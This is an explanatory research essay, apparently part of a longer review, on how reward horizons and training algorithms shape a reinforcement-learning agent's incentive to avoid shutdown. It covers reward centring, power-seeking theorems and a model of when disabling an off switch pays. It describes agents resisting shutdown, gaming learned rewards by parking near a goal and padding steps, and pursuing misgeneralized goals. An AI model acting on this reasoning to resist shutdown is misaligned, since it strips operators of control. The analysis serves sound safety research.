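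Dewanto and Gallagher trained agents under both models of ending, on a grid-navigation task and a taxi task. Some agents maximised total reward per episode, with a permanent end, and others maximised average reward, with restarts. Both kinds reached the same performance, but the average-reward agents reached it faster. They conclude that converting one model into the other is sound as long as every policy eventually reaches an end. That condition does not hold for a machine that could run forever by blocking its operator.

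The two objectives can favor different policies even when every episode ends. Suppose one policy earns 10 in an episode of five steps, another earns 12 in an episode of ten, and each reset takes one more step. The second has the higher total, but the first earns 1.67 per step against 1.09, so an average-reward agent would choose the shorter episodes. The grid task could not show this difference because every move there gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, which makes the quickest route best by either measure.

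### Reset costs

The conflict does appear in robots that learn to move. In *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, Farrahi and Mahmood (2025) trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm that also rewards an agent for varying its actions. A fall usually ends the episode in this task, but they changed the software so that it only moved the robot to its next starting position. In most runs the robot then earned more reward per step than with episodic training, but its total reward between resets was less than 1,000, about what it would have earned by standing still. Diving forward and falling gave it more speed than hopping, and the simulator set it upright after every fall.

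Hopper's reward included a bonus of 1 for every step without a fall. At γ = 0.99, a fall loses the robot future bonuses worth about 100 if no rewards follow it, but only one bonus if the robot restarts immediately. Farrahi and Mahmood removed the bonus and penalized each fall by 500, after which the robot performed as well as it did with episodic training. Their algorithm still discounts rewards, but it also subtracts a running average from them. Its performance depended less on γ than the episodic version's did, especially when γ was near 1.

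Engineers call such a penalty a reset cost. Hisaki and Ono report that an earlier average-reward algorithm, ATRPO, fixed it at 100 for simulated robots. The best amount varies with the task, so their own algorithm, RVI-SAC, lets the designer set a target reset frequency instead of a cost. In their experiments, the target was one reset per 1,000 steps. A small extra network estimates how often the robot currently falls, and the algorithm raises the reset cost when the estimate is above the target and lowers it when the estimate is below.

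Hisaki and Ono compared RVI-SAC with ordinary SAC at discount factors (γ) of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999 on six simulated robots. RVI-SAC matched or beat the best SAC setting on five. SAC needed γ = 0.999 on a swimming robot but did better with 0.99 on the others. Adamczyk and colleagues also found that SAC could solve the swimming task only after careful tuning of γ. To check whether the reset cost explained the improvement, Hisaki and Ono gave SAC the same automatically adjusted reset cost. RVI-SAC still did better on all four robots that can fall. On one of these, the four-legged Ant, they also tried fixed reset costs of 0, 10, 100, 250 and 500, and every setting except 10 reduced performance.

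Wan and colleagues tested reset costs of 1 and 100 with algorithms that discount, and counted resets over 10,000 steps. With SAC on a humanoid robot, the higher cost cut resets from 215 to 2, while the reward per step, excluding the reset cost, hardly changed, at 7.64 and 7.61. Results were worse in other cases, such as DDPG on Ant, where the reward per step fell from 7.1 to 4.6 and resets rose slightly, from 21 to 29. Wan and colleagues conclude that the reset cost needs tuning like any other setting and that how to choose it remains an open problem.

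A designer could apply a reset cost to one kind of ending and not another, for example by penalizing a robot for falling but not for being switched off by an operator. The robot would then have a strong incentive to stay upright but, if the operator soon restarted it, only a weak incentive to avoid the operator.

### Reward centring

Naik and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their method, reward centring, keeps the discount factor but subtracts an estimate of the average reward, written R̄, from every reward. After each step, the agent calculates the TD error

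δ = R − R̄ + γV(S′) − V(S)

It then uses this error twice, to correct the value of the state it has just left and to correct the average:

V(S) ← V(S) + αδ

R̄ ← R̄ + ηαδ

The setting η controls how fast the average moves compared with the values.

A simpler version moves R̄ towards each new reward. That works when the agent learns about the policy it is following, but it can fail when the data come from a different policy. Naik and colleagues showed this on their row of seven states, where the random policy they wanted to evaluate earns 0.25 per step. They collected data with a policy that moved right 70% of the time. The simple estimate settled near 0.5, while the version based on the TD error came much closer to 0.25. An error of k in the average shifts every value by k/(1−γ), so the simple estimate's error of about 0.25 shifts them by about 25 at γ = 0.99.

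Their main test with Q-learning was a queueing task. Jobs with priorities of 1, 2, 4 or 8 arrive one at a time, and the agent accepts or rejects each one depending on how many servers are free. Accepting a job earns a reward proportional to its priority. The table gives the typical size of the agents' learned values at the end of training.

| Discount factor γ | Without centring | With centring |
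|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 268 | 0.4 |
| 0.999 | 1,434 | 0.5 |

Without centring, the values grew roughly as 1/(1−γ) up to γ = 0.99. The value at the largest γ was only about half of what that pattern predicts, which suggests that the agent was still learning when training stopped. The agent also performed worse at discount factors close to 1. With centring, it performed as well as or better than the ordinary version at every discount factor. Adding a constant between −8 and 8 to all rewards substantially changed how the ordinary agent learned but made almost no difference to the centred one. Naik and colleagues saw similar patterns when agents pushed a puck to a target, balanced a pendulum and caught falling fruit.

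Wan and colleagues later added centring to five algorithms and tested them on simulated robots and Atari games. Centring improved performance or left it about the same. On the robots, the average improvement ranged from 9% for one algorithm to 158% for SAC, although a single swimming task accounts for most of SAC's figure. Performance still declined at high discount factors, but much less sharply than without centring.

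Centring does not change the best policy in a continuing task, because it shifts every reward by the same constant. The agent can recover the original values by adding R̄/(1−γ) to the centred ones, so small centred values are not evidence that it gives less weight to the future.

### Centring when a stop is worth zero

Naik and colleagues designed reward centring for continuing tasks and say it does not apply directly to episodic ones. For example, in a grid where every step to the goal gives a reward of −1, centring turns every reward into 0, so all routes look equally good. Their equations can be used to work out how centring would affect an agent with an off switch worth zero, but neither they nor Wan and colleagues tested this.

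Suppose the parcel machine uses the correct average reward of 1, and the software still fixes the value of being off at 0. Each parcel now earns 1 − 1 = 0, so running is worth 0 as well, whatever the discount factor. If an agent had many running states, some would have values above zero and some below, but their average, weighted by how often the agent visits each state, would be zero. This removes the gap of 100 between running and being off at γ = 0.99. Sorting is still worth more than switching off, but only by 1, because the step spent switching off earns 0 − 1 = −1.

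In effect, the software now treats being off as no worse than being in a typical running state, as though a restart followed at once. If the stop is permanent, the machine will switch off too readily. Suppose a rare jam takes ten steps to clear, during which the machine earns no reward. At γ = 0.99, a jammed machine without centring is worth 90.4, so it should clear the jam. With centring, it is worth 90.4 − 100 = −9.6, while switching off is worth −1, so the machine would switch itself off.

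All this depends on how the software handles the off state. If it treats off as an ordinary state that earns 0 at every step, centring subtracts 1 from each of those zeros too. Being off is then worth −100 at γ = 0.99, which restores the full gap of 100.

Errors in the average matter more when the off state's value stays fixed at zero. If the estimate is too low by k, every running state gains k/(1−γ) and the off state gains nothing. With an estimate of 0.95, k is 0.05, so running is worth 5 at γ = 0.99 and 50 at γ = 0.999. With an estimate of 1.05, those values become −5 and −50, and the machine would switch off. Switching off looks better than sorting forever once the average is overestimated by just over 1% at γ = 0.99, or by about 11% at γ = 0.9.

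The TD-error version of centring also tends to leave the average slightly too low. If a parcel machine always sorts and both estimates start at zero, R̄ equals η times V, and the value of running settles at 1/(1−γ+η). With η = 0.1, this is 5 at γ = 0.9, 9.1 at γ = 0.99 and 9.9 at γ = 0.999, compared with 10, 100 and 1,000 without centring. A longer horizon would still raise the learned value of running, but not above 10.

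## Theorems and formal models of shutdown avoidance at different horizons

So far, the parcel machine has had reason to avoid its off switch only because running is worth up to r/(1−γ) and being off is worth zero. But an agent can have reason to avoid shutdown even when being off gives as much reward, on average, as any other option. Suppose a robot must choose one of ten rooms, all one step away, and stay there forever. Each room gives its own reward per step, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The robot stays on in nine of the rooms and is off in the tenth, where it still collects the reward. Nine times out of ten, the room with the highest reward is one where the robot stays on. With n such rooms and one off room, the probability is n/(n+1).

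Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed the theory behind this example in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They attach a reward to every state, including the off state, and an agent that shuts down keeps receiving the off state's reward forever. Shutdown is therefore the best outcome under some reward functions, and their theorems concern how many reward functions this is true of.

### Power with the horizon taken out

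Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to earn reward from there onwards, across a range of possible reward functions:

power(s) = (1−γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the value of state s under the best policy for a given reward function, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward the agent can't affect, since it is already in s. The remaining rewards start one step later, so dividing by γ undoes one step of discounting. Multiplying by 1−γ then gives a reward per step, so the result doesn't grow just because the horizon is longer.

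Suppose again that rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The off state gives an average reward of 0.5 per step. An agent that can settle either in its current state or in one other state will pick the one with the higher reward, which averages 2/3 per step.

| State | Average best value at γ = 0.9 | Average best value at γ = 0.99 | Power at any γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 5 | 50 | 0.50 |
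| Free to settle in either of two states | 6.5 | 66.5 | 0.67 |

Lengthening the horizon from 10 steps to 100 raises the difference in value from 1.5 to 16.5, but the difference in power stays at 1/6. Power can also fall as the horizon grows. Turner and colleagues give the example of a state whose neighbour the agent can visit only every other step. The state's power falls from 0.61 at γ = 0.5 to 0.58 as γ approaches 1, because the agent can collect the neighbour's reward on the next step but not on every step after that.

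The best move does not always lead to the state with more power. In one example, moving north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and moving north-east to one with a power of 2/3, yet north is the best move for only a third of reward functions. Power averages the reward an agent could earn, so a few large gains can raise it, while the best move depends only on which option yields more reward.

### Which results need a long horizon

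Turner and colleagues avoid assuming that rewards are uniform or independent by counting permutations. They take any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. One action "tends" to be better than another if it is better under at least as many of these shuffled reward functions as the other is.

Some of their theorems hold at every discount factor. If the futures open to an agent in one state include a copy of the futures open in another, with the states relabelled but the timing unchanged, the first state tends to have at least as much power. Under further conditions on which states the agent can reach, moving towards the larger set of futures also tends to be optimal. The ten rooms meet these conditions because they are all one step away, so the 90% share is the same for a short-sighted robot and a far-sighted one.

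Exact copies are rare, however. Suppose that the nine rooms where the robot stays on lie beyond a corridor, which has a random reward of its own, while the off room is still one step away. The robot should now switch off if

off room's reward > (1−γ) × corridor's reward + γ × best of the nine other rewards

If rewards are drawn uniformly at random and there are n rooms beyond the corridor, the share of reward functions for which the agent should avoid the off room is (1−γ)/2 + γn/(n+1).

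| Discount factor γ | Share that favour avoiding the off room (n = 9) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 89.6% |
| Approaching 1 | 90% |

At γ = 0, which Turner and colleagues treat as the limit of ever smaller discount factors, the robot picks the next state with the higher reward, regardless of what lies beyond the corridor. But a fairly short horizon is enough to restore most of the tendency to avoid shutdown. Cutting the horizon from 100 steps to 10 lowers the share by less than four percentage points.

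Turner and colleagues' broader results about shutdown are for γ = 1, where the agent maximises average reward, so all that matters is where it can end up. They prove that such an agent tends not to settle in any particular state when others are available. Since it can never leave a terminal state, it tends to avoid entering one. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, though few of them resemble the game's usual score.

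Power changes continuously with the discount factor γ, so an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left the corresponding question about optimal actions to future work. They conjectured that, near γ = 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) studies the same tendency without discounting, using finite decision trees in which the agent cares only about the final outcome, so no reward builds up along the way. It argues that such results are more likely to predict behaviour if future agents have opportunities to gain absolute or near-absolute power. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner likewise found that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking rises with the power at stake, and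 extended the theory to many suboptimal decision procedures.

### From optimal policies to trained agents

A trained agent may pursue a goal other than the reward its designers used. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that the agent learns some goal during training, which they model as a reward function. This could be any reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent that learned to reach the coin would have behaved the same as one that learned to reach the end. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

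Krakovna and Kramar then assume that training picks one of the candidates at random. The agent is in a new situation, from which it cannot reach any state it visited in training, and it can either shut down or do something else. Training never tested the rewards of these new states, so shuffling those rewards among the states turns one candidate into another.

In this model, no reward is negative and shutdown gives its reward T only once. Suppose that shutdown is the best choice, and that the agent could instead visit another state repeatedly, receiving R each time. Let V be the discounted number of visits it could make. Since shutdown is best, T is at least R × V, so T is greater than R whenever V is above 1. If we swap the two rewards, the visits are worth T × V and shutdown is worth only R, so the agent should stay on. If n states have a V above 1, each candidate reward function that favours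 shutdown has n counterparts that favour staying on. At least n/(n+1) of the candidates with a preference therefore favour staying on.

The discount factor enters through V. If the agent reaches a state after d steps and can then stay there, V = γ^(d−1)/(1−γ). For a state one step away, V exceeds 1 at any γ greater than 0. For a state 10 steps away, γ must exceed about 0.82, and for one 100 steps away, about 0.966, which is an effective horizon of roughly 30 steps. Suppose nine such states are one step away and ninety are 100 steps away. At γ = 0.99, all 99 meet the condition and the guaranteed share is 99%. At γ = 0.9, only the nearest nine meet it and the guaranteed share is 90%. At γ = 0, no state meets the condition and the theorem guarantees nothing.

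### What these shares can predict

Both sets of theorems count reward functions, and a count predicts behaviour only if real agents are about as likely to end up with one reward function as another. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that this assumption is the weak point in Turner and colleagues' case. An agent that values being off at 3 and every other state at 2 or less should shut down. Most ways of reassigning those values among the states would make it stay on, but the agent acts on the values it has, and it did not necessarily get them by luck. Similarly, a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her was not just as likely to have the opposite preference.

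He also imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it, at any discount factor. Designers could then remove the danger by offering agents a Dreamland. This may seem too easy, probably because a sensible agent would value all those states much alike, in which case the number of states is not a good guide to what it would do.

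The ten-room example has the same weakness. If we divide the off room into ten, each with its own random reward but with the robot equally inactive in all of them, the share of reward functions that favour staying on falls from 90% to 9/19, or 47%.

Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that some shuffled versions of a reward function may be more likely than others. They also caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. Thorstad adds that avoiding shutdown falls well short of disempowering humanity, since power as Turner and colleagues define it would be just as useful to an agent that wanted to save the whales.

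Krakovna and Kramar model the training process but assume it leaves every candidate equally likely. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad objects that trained systems learn features of situations and apply them to new cases. A model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if its training included no albino snakes. Similarly, an agent that has learned to honour some shutdown requests may honour others in new situations. He accepts that current training may include too few shutdown requests, but that concern does not come from the theorem.

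The CoinRun result fits his objection better than it fits the assumption of random choice. The agent learned an unintended goal, but that goal was closely tied to what it had experienced. The same doubt applies to the effect of the horizon. Raising γ increases the proportion of candidates that favour staying on, but trained agents will reflect that proportion only if training samples the candidates roughly evenly.

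### When removing a shutdown risk is worth the cost

If we know an agent's rewards, we can calculate its best choice without counting reward functions. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves that, among agents that meet certain conditions, more patient agents will give up more to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) quantifies this trade-off in a simple model.

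An AI system earns r per step while it runs. If it accepts human control, its operators shut it down permanently with probability p at each step. It can instead remove that risk for good by, for example, disabling the off switch. This has a one-off cost C and takes up the first step, during which it earns nothing. The values of the two courses are

accept the risk: r/(1 − γ(1−p))

remove the risk: γr/(1−γ) − C

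The first is the value of a machine that may break down after each parcel. At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, accepting the risk is worth 50.25r and removing it is worth 99r − C, so removing it is better if C is below 48.75r. In the next table, p stays at 0.01 and all values are in units of r.

| Discount factor γ | Accept the risk | Remove it at C = 0 | Highest C worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1 | None |
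| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9 | None |
| 0.95 | 16.8 | 19 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 |
| 0.999 | 91.0 | 999 | 908 |

Here a shorter horizon does change the decision. To find where the preference reverses at C = 0, we set the two values equal and cancel r:

γ/(1−γ) = 1/(1 − γ(1−p))

Multiplying out gives (1−p)γ² − 2γ + 1 = 0. The solution below 1 is γ = (1−√p)/(1−p), which simplifies to 1/(1+√p). At p = 0.01, γ is about 0.909, which gives an effective horizon of 11 steps.

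In general, the reversal occurs at a horizon of 1 + 1/√p steps, while the average wait for a shutdown is 1/p steps. With a 1% risk per step, a horizon just over 11 steps is enough to justify acting against a shutdown an average of 100 steps away. With a 0.01% risk, the reversal occurs at a horizon of 101 steps, and the average wait is 10,000.

The reversal at C = 0 occurs only because the system gives up reward in its first step to disable the switch. If it could disable the switch and still earn r in that step, doing so would be worth r/(1−γ), which is more than accepting the risk at any γ above 0. In this model, a short horizon therefore protects the operators only when the system must give up immediate reward to resist.

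Saklakov also assumes that the attempt always succeeds. Suppose it succeeds with probability q and failure means immediate shutdown. At C = 0 and p = 0.01, the attempt is worthwhile at γ = 0.99 only if q is above 51%, while at γ = 0.999 a 10% chance is enough. At γ = 0.9, the attempt is not worth the lost step even if it is certain to succeed.

He represents an aligned system as one for which C is larger than any possible gain, for instance because its reward function heavily penalises harming or disobeying people. The required penalty depends on the horizon. At p = 0.01, a penalty of 50r would deter a system with γ = 0.99, but not one with γ = 0.999, whose gain would far exceed it.

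The model treats shutdown as a random hazard that gives the system no information. Thorstad makes a related objection to Thornley's theorem, arguing that a shutdown request is evidence that carrying on may do harm, and that a system that cares about harm should take it into account. Suppose that, after such a request, the parcel machine assigns probability h to further parcels doing harm, and counts a harmful parcel as −1 and a useful one as 1. Carrying on forever is then worth (1−2h)/(1−γ). If h is above one half, the machine should stop at every discount factor, and a longer horizon strengthens its reason to stop. A machine that earns reward for every parcel, harmful or not, has no such reason, and Saklakov's comparison still applies to it.

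## How a value estimate could become a preference for continuing

The machine in Saklakov's comparison calculates two sums and chooses the option with the larger one. If running stopped earning reward, the same calculation would lead it to switch off. An attachment to running would have to persist after the reward that produced it ended, and a high value estimate doesn't guarantee that such an attachment will form. Whether it does depends largely on where the agent stores the estimate and how training uses it.

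### The critic and the policy

An agent trained by Q-learning acts directly on its value estimates, taking whichever available action has the highest value. A gap of 100 between the values of running and being off is therefore part of the agent that engineers deploy.

Many other algorithms divide the work between two neural networks. The policy, or actor, chooses the actions. The critic estimates the value of states, and the training software uses these estimates to judge how well each action turned out. *Boundary Control of a Modified Timoshenko-Ehrenfest Beam via Reduced-Order Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the controller of an elastic beam this way, using a common algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). Its policy and critic have the same design, two layers of 64 neurons, but separate weights. The critic learns by comparing its predictions with the returns the policy collects.

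Developers often discard the critic after training. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that writes software, gives the critic information that the policy never receives, such as whether the finished code passed its tests and what happened in later turns. This works because only the policy is deployed. *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (2025), which studies agents that communicate through their actions, also removes the critic after training. Discarding the critic can mean discarding a network as large as the agent. In *T1* (2026), which trains a language model to carry out long tasks in a computer terminal, the agent and critic are separate networks of 122 billion parameters each. Some language models are trained without a critic.

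*Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) describes deploying the policy alone as the usual practice, but proposes keeping the critic to guide the search for better text. Value estimates in such a system still affect what the model does after training. When the policy is deployed alone, a preference for continuing can persist only if training has passed it from the critic to the policy.

A policy may also contain its own value estimates. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained small networks to predict from a language model's internal activity whether it would answer a question correctly. The networks could do this using less than 1% of the model's neurons, before the model had written any of its answer. Setting to zero the 1% of neurons in a single layer chosen by this method cut one model's accuracy on maths problems from 75% to an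 average of 20% across the four layers tested. Setting the same number of randomly chosen neurons to zero left accuracy at about 75%.

Xu and colleagues call this causal evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons might simply have unusually large activity. They also measured value as the chance of a correct final answer, with no term for how long the model keeps running. Still, discarding the critic does not remove all information about value from an agent.

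### What the critic passes on

Training adjusts the policy by making some actions more likely and others less. In its basic form, each update raises the log-probability of the action just taken, in proportion to a score. Suppose the score were simply the value of the current state, b, whatever the agent did. The average update would then be

b × Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = b × Σ ∇π(a) = b × ∇1 = 0

Here π(a) is the probability of action a, and ∇ is the change with respect to the policy's weights. The probabilities always add up to 1, so they cannot all rise at once, and the pushes cancel. *Boundary Control of a Modified Timoshenko-Ehrenfest Beam via Reduced-Order Reinforcement Learning* proves this as a lemma for any score that depends only on the state. Therefore, giving a running state a value of 100 does not by itself change the policy.

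The policy learns from the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the average value of the actions the policy would take in that state. Suppose an operator is about to switch off the parcel machine after the current parcel. While sorting that parcel, the machine can also press a button that cancels the shutdown, without losing any reward. An untrained policy presses the button half the time, and pressing it keeps the machine running forever.

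value if it presses = r + γr/(1−γ)

value if it does not press = r

average of the two = r + γr/(2(1−γ))

The advantage of pressing is therefore γr/(2(1−γ)), and the advantage of not pressing is the negative of that. With r = 1, these are ±49.5 at γ = 0.99 and ±0.5 at γ = 0.5.

The machine might instead face an ordinary choice between two belts. One has an extra parcel worth 1 now, and the machine carries on identically afterwards whichever belt it chooses. If the policy picks each belt half the time, the advantage is +0.5 for the belt with the extra parcel and −0.5 for the other, at every discount factor.

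| Discount factor γ | Advantage of averting the stop | Advantage of the extra parcel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 0.5 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 499.5 | 0.5 | 999 |

The horizon sets how strongly training reinforces averting a stop relative to everything else the machine learns. At γ = 0.99, if a shutdown threat comes up once for every 99 belt choices, averting it contributes as much reinforcement as all 99 choices together.

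The ratio is a poor guide to where training ends up, though. Pressing the button carries no penalty, so it still has a positive advantage at γ = 0.5, and a machine that trains for long enough will learn to press it nearly every time. With plain gradient updates of the same small step size, it would need about 99 times as many updates as at γ = 0.99. The advantage is zero only at γ = 0.

The reinforcement also fades as the behaviour becomes reliable. At γ = 0.99, a machine that presses 99% of the time gets an advantage of only 0.99 for pressing. A machine that always presses gets no advantage, even though its running state has the highest possible value.

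PPO weakens the link between the size of an advantage and how much behaviour changes. It stops reinforcing an action once its probability has changed by a set amount within a round of updates, which is 20% in *T1*. An action with a 99-fold advantage therefore cannot become 99 times as likely in one round.

The value estimate becomes a preference for continuing only if the machine faces threatened shutdowns in training and sometimes prevents one. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen, 2025) suggests that many current models didn't learn some kinds of cheating that would have earned them more reward, because they never tried them during training. Similarly, if nobody interrupts a parcel machine during training, its critic could assign running a value of 1,000 while its policy learns nothing about off switches.

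For a preference to form, the agent's own action must also affect whether the shutdown goes ahead. If chance decides that, single episodes still yield estimates of plus and minus 49.5, but the same action receives both. Over many episodes they cancel, and a longer horizon only makes the training noisier.

### How a means could become an end

A policy that presses the button has learned a behaviour that served its reward. Some researchers expect agents to come to value such behaviours for their own sake. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, by Herd, Read and colleagues, describes "motivation drift", in which whatever predicts reward becomes rewarding in itself. People learn to pursue money this way, and the new goal can persist after the original reason for it is gone. For example, someone who helps the poor out of religious duty may lose their faith but keep helping, with a new justification.

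If artificial agents learn similarly, running is an obvious candidate for something they would come to value, because an agent rewarded at every step gets all of its reward while running. As a remedy, Herd and colleagues consider keeping the agent's goals fixed and making it work out each time whether an action serves them. A machine built this way would stop valuing running as soon as it could see that no more parcels were coming. But its designers would have to specify the goals exactly, and planning every decision from scratch takes far more computing than acting on stored values.

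A trained agent has shown something close to motivation drift in a video game. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained with PPO in mazes containing keys and chests. It earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest took one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys displayed in a corner of the screen.

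Keys had value in training but no reward of their own, and the agent went on collecting them after they had lost their value. An agent could treat staying active the same way. But the experiment doesn't show how the agent came to keep collecting keys. Collecting every key was the right behaviour in all the training mazes, so the policy could have learned it as a habit without adopting any of the critic's value estimates. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the agent met them more often than it opened chests. They did not vary the discount factor.

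Mallen describes a more general route. An AI might pursue reward only as a step towards some later aim. If it never has occasion to do anything else during training, the parts of the network that represent the later aim go unused and may degrade, leaving an AI that seeks reward for its own sake. Similarly, a policy that keeps itself on only because, and only while, doing so earns reward needs some way of checking that it still does. If staying on always earns reward in training, a simpler policy that keeps itself on without checking will score equally well.

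### Rewards that contain value

Value can also reach the policy through the reward function. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens when a reward function meant to express what people want also includes part of the value of each state. They call a reward function r̂ mixed, or "conflated", to degree β if

c r̂ + k = (1−β)r + βV

where r is the true reward and V is the relative value of each state under the best policy. The constants c and k allow for rescaling and shifting, which do not affect which policy has the highest average reward. At β = 0 the function would be the true reward, and at β = 1 it is pure value.

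Their example has three states. In the waiting state, the agent receives a reward of 0 and has a small chance ε per step of moving to the intermediate state. There it receives −1 and can either stay or move to the goal. The goal gives a large reward M and then returns the agent to the waiting state. The best policy is to keep moving round this loop, and the worst is to stay in the intermediate state once there, which averages −1 per step.

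With M = 100 and ε = 1%, the loop takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. The next table uses a mixture of 3% and sets the relative value of the waiting state to zero.

| State | True reward | Relative value | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 97.1 | 1.94 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.97 |

The intermediate state has a high value because the goal is one step away. Under the mixed reward, an agent that stays there receives 1.94 per step, while one that goes round the loop averages 1.00. The agent therefore stays one step short of the goal and receives the worst possible true reward.

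Marklund and colleagues prove that this can happen with any degree of mixing if M is large enough and ε is small enough. For a 10% mixture, their proof needs M above 900 and ε below 1/30. But slight mixing is not harmful in every task. In the example above, the loop is still narrowly the best policy with a 2% mixture. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem in tasks where an agent can seldom revisit high-reward states but can easily remain in a state with high value and low reward.

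A second theorem shows how mixing could arise unintentionally. Software that learns rewards from people's choices between clips, as described earlier, counts only the reward within each clip. Marklund and colleagues assume that people also add the value of the clip's last state. If two clips show one move each from the same starting state, the reward for that state cancels, and the clips differ only in the value of their destinations. The software attributes this whole difference to reward. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward function equals the value function plus a constant, so β is 1. In the three-state example with ε = 1%, the agent then parks itself whenever M is above about 1.01. Longer clips contain more real reward, so the mixture is only partial.

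In a 2018 experiment, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to climb a ladder to get a key. It stopped at the top rung and stayed there, collecting learned reward for being close to the key.

Marklund and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which the people who supply an agent's rewards want it to shut down, but the rewards make staying on attractive. Steps towards shutdown have high value, so a mixed reward function rewards the agent for taking them. Since those rewards end once the agent is off, it may do better to keep preparing to shut down and never finish. This mechanism is quite different from the usual worry that an agent must stay on to do its job.

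### Mixing in discounted value

Marklund and colleagues use average reward and relative value, so their results have no discount factor. If every state gives the same reward, all relative values are zero and mixing adds nothing. Discounted value gives a different answer because it includes the constant shared by all running states. The calculations below apply their formula to discounted value, which Marklund and colleagues do not do.

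For the parcel machine at γ = 0.99, a mixture of 99% reward and 1% value gives 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99 for each step the machine runs. At γ = 0.9, it gives 1.09. Each step the machine is off still gives 0.

Doubling the reward for sorting is harmless if the machine can only sort. Problems arise when it can be on without sorting. An idle machine that could begin sorting at the next step earns no true reward, but its state has a value of 99 at γ = 0.99 and 9 at γ = 0.9. The same mixture gives it a reward of 0.99 or 0.09 for each idle step.

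Now suppose the parcels run out for good, the learned reward function stays the same, and the machine can collect a one-off reward of 20 for switching itself off. Under the true reward, it should switch off. With γ = 0.99 throughout, idling forever is worth 0.99/0.01 = 99, so the machine stays on. With γ = 0.9 throughout, idling forever is worth 0.09/0.1 = 0.9, so it switches off.

However, the two uses of γ need not match. If the value in the reward function comes from people's choices, it reflects how far ahead those people look, and shortening the agent's horizon does not change it. A machine that receives a reward of 0.99 per idle step but is trained at γ = 0.9 values idling at 9.9. It would accept the 20 to switch off but refuse 9. Even at γ = 0, it would rather idle than switch off for nothing, because the reward for being on is now immediate.

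Designers can produce similar effects themselves when they reward intermediate steps to speed up learning. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a model to edit videos, with one reward for the result and another for good practice, such as inspecting the footage. Late in training, the model kept calling tools to gather evidence and often did not commit to a final edit. Its reward for good practice rose while its reward for results fell. Phasing out the practice reward partway through training largely fixed this.

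In *ScalePRM* (2025), a model rewarded partly for the average quality of its steps learned to pad its solutions to maths problems. One solution grew from 19 steps to 39 as the model broke simple additions into several calculations. *Stop Summation* (2025) found that adding up step rewards produced a model that kept thinking without solving the problem, while a poorly chosen baseline (the amount subtracted from the rewards to get advantages) produced solutions of a single step. Longer activity was a by-product of how each scheme counted its rewards. None of these experiments tested whether the models would resist an interruption.

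### Why the estimate may remain a prediction

The opposing case is that a critic only forecasts reward, which is different from pursuing it. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that agents trained with algorithms such as PPO will not generally come to value even reward itself, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the parts of its network that recognise rubbish, grab it and carry it. The robot need not represent reward at all, let alone a critic's estimate of future reward.

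Turner anticipates the reply that the agent might learn to pursue reward anyway, because reward was present each time. But if a robot always worked in a blue room, the blue walls would also be present each time, and nobody would expect it to pursue them. Running is similar. It accompanies every reward, but if nothing in training ever threatens it, none of the agent's actions gets credit for preserving it. On this view, the parcel machine learns to sort parcels and learns no preference about the off switch. The advantage calculation gives the same result until training includes stops that the machine can avert. After that, by Turner's own account, training strengthens the computations that avert them.

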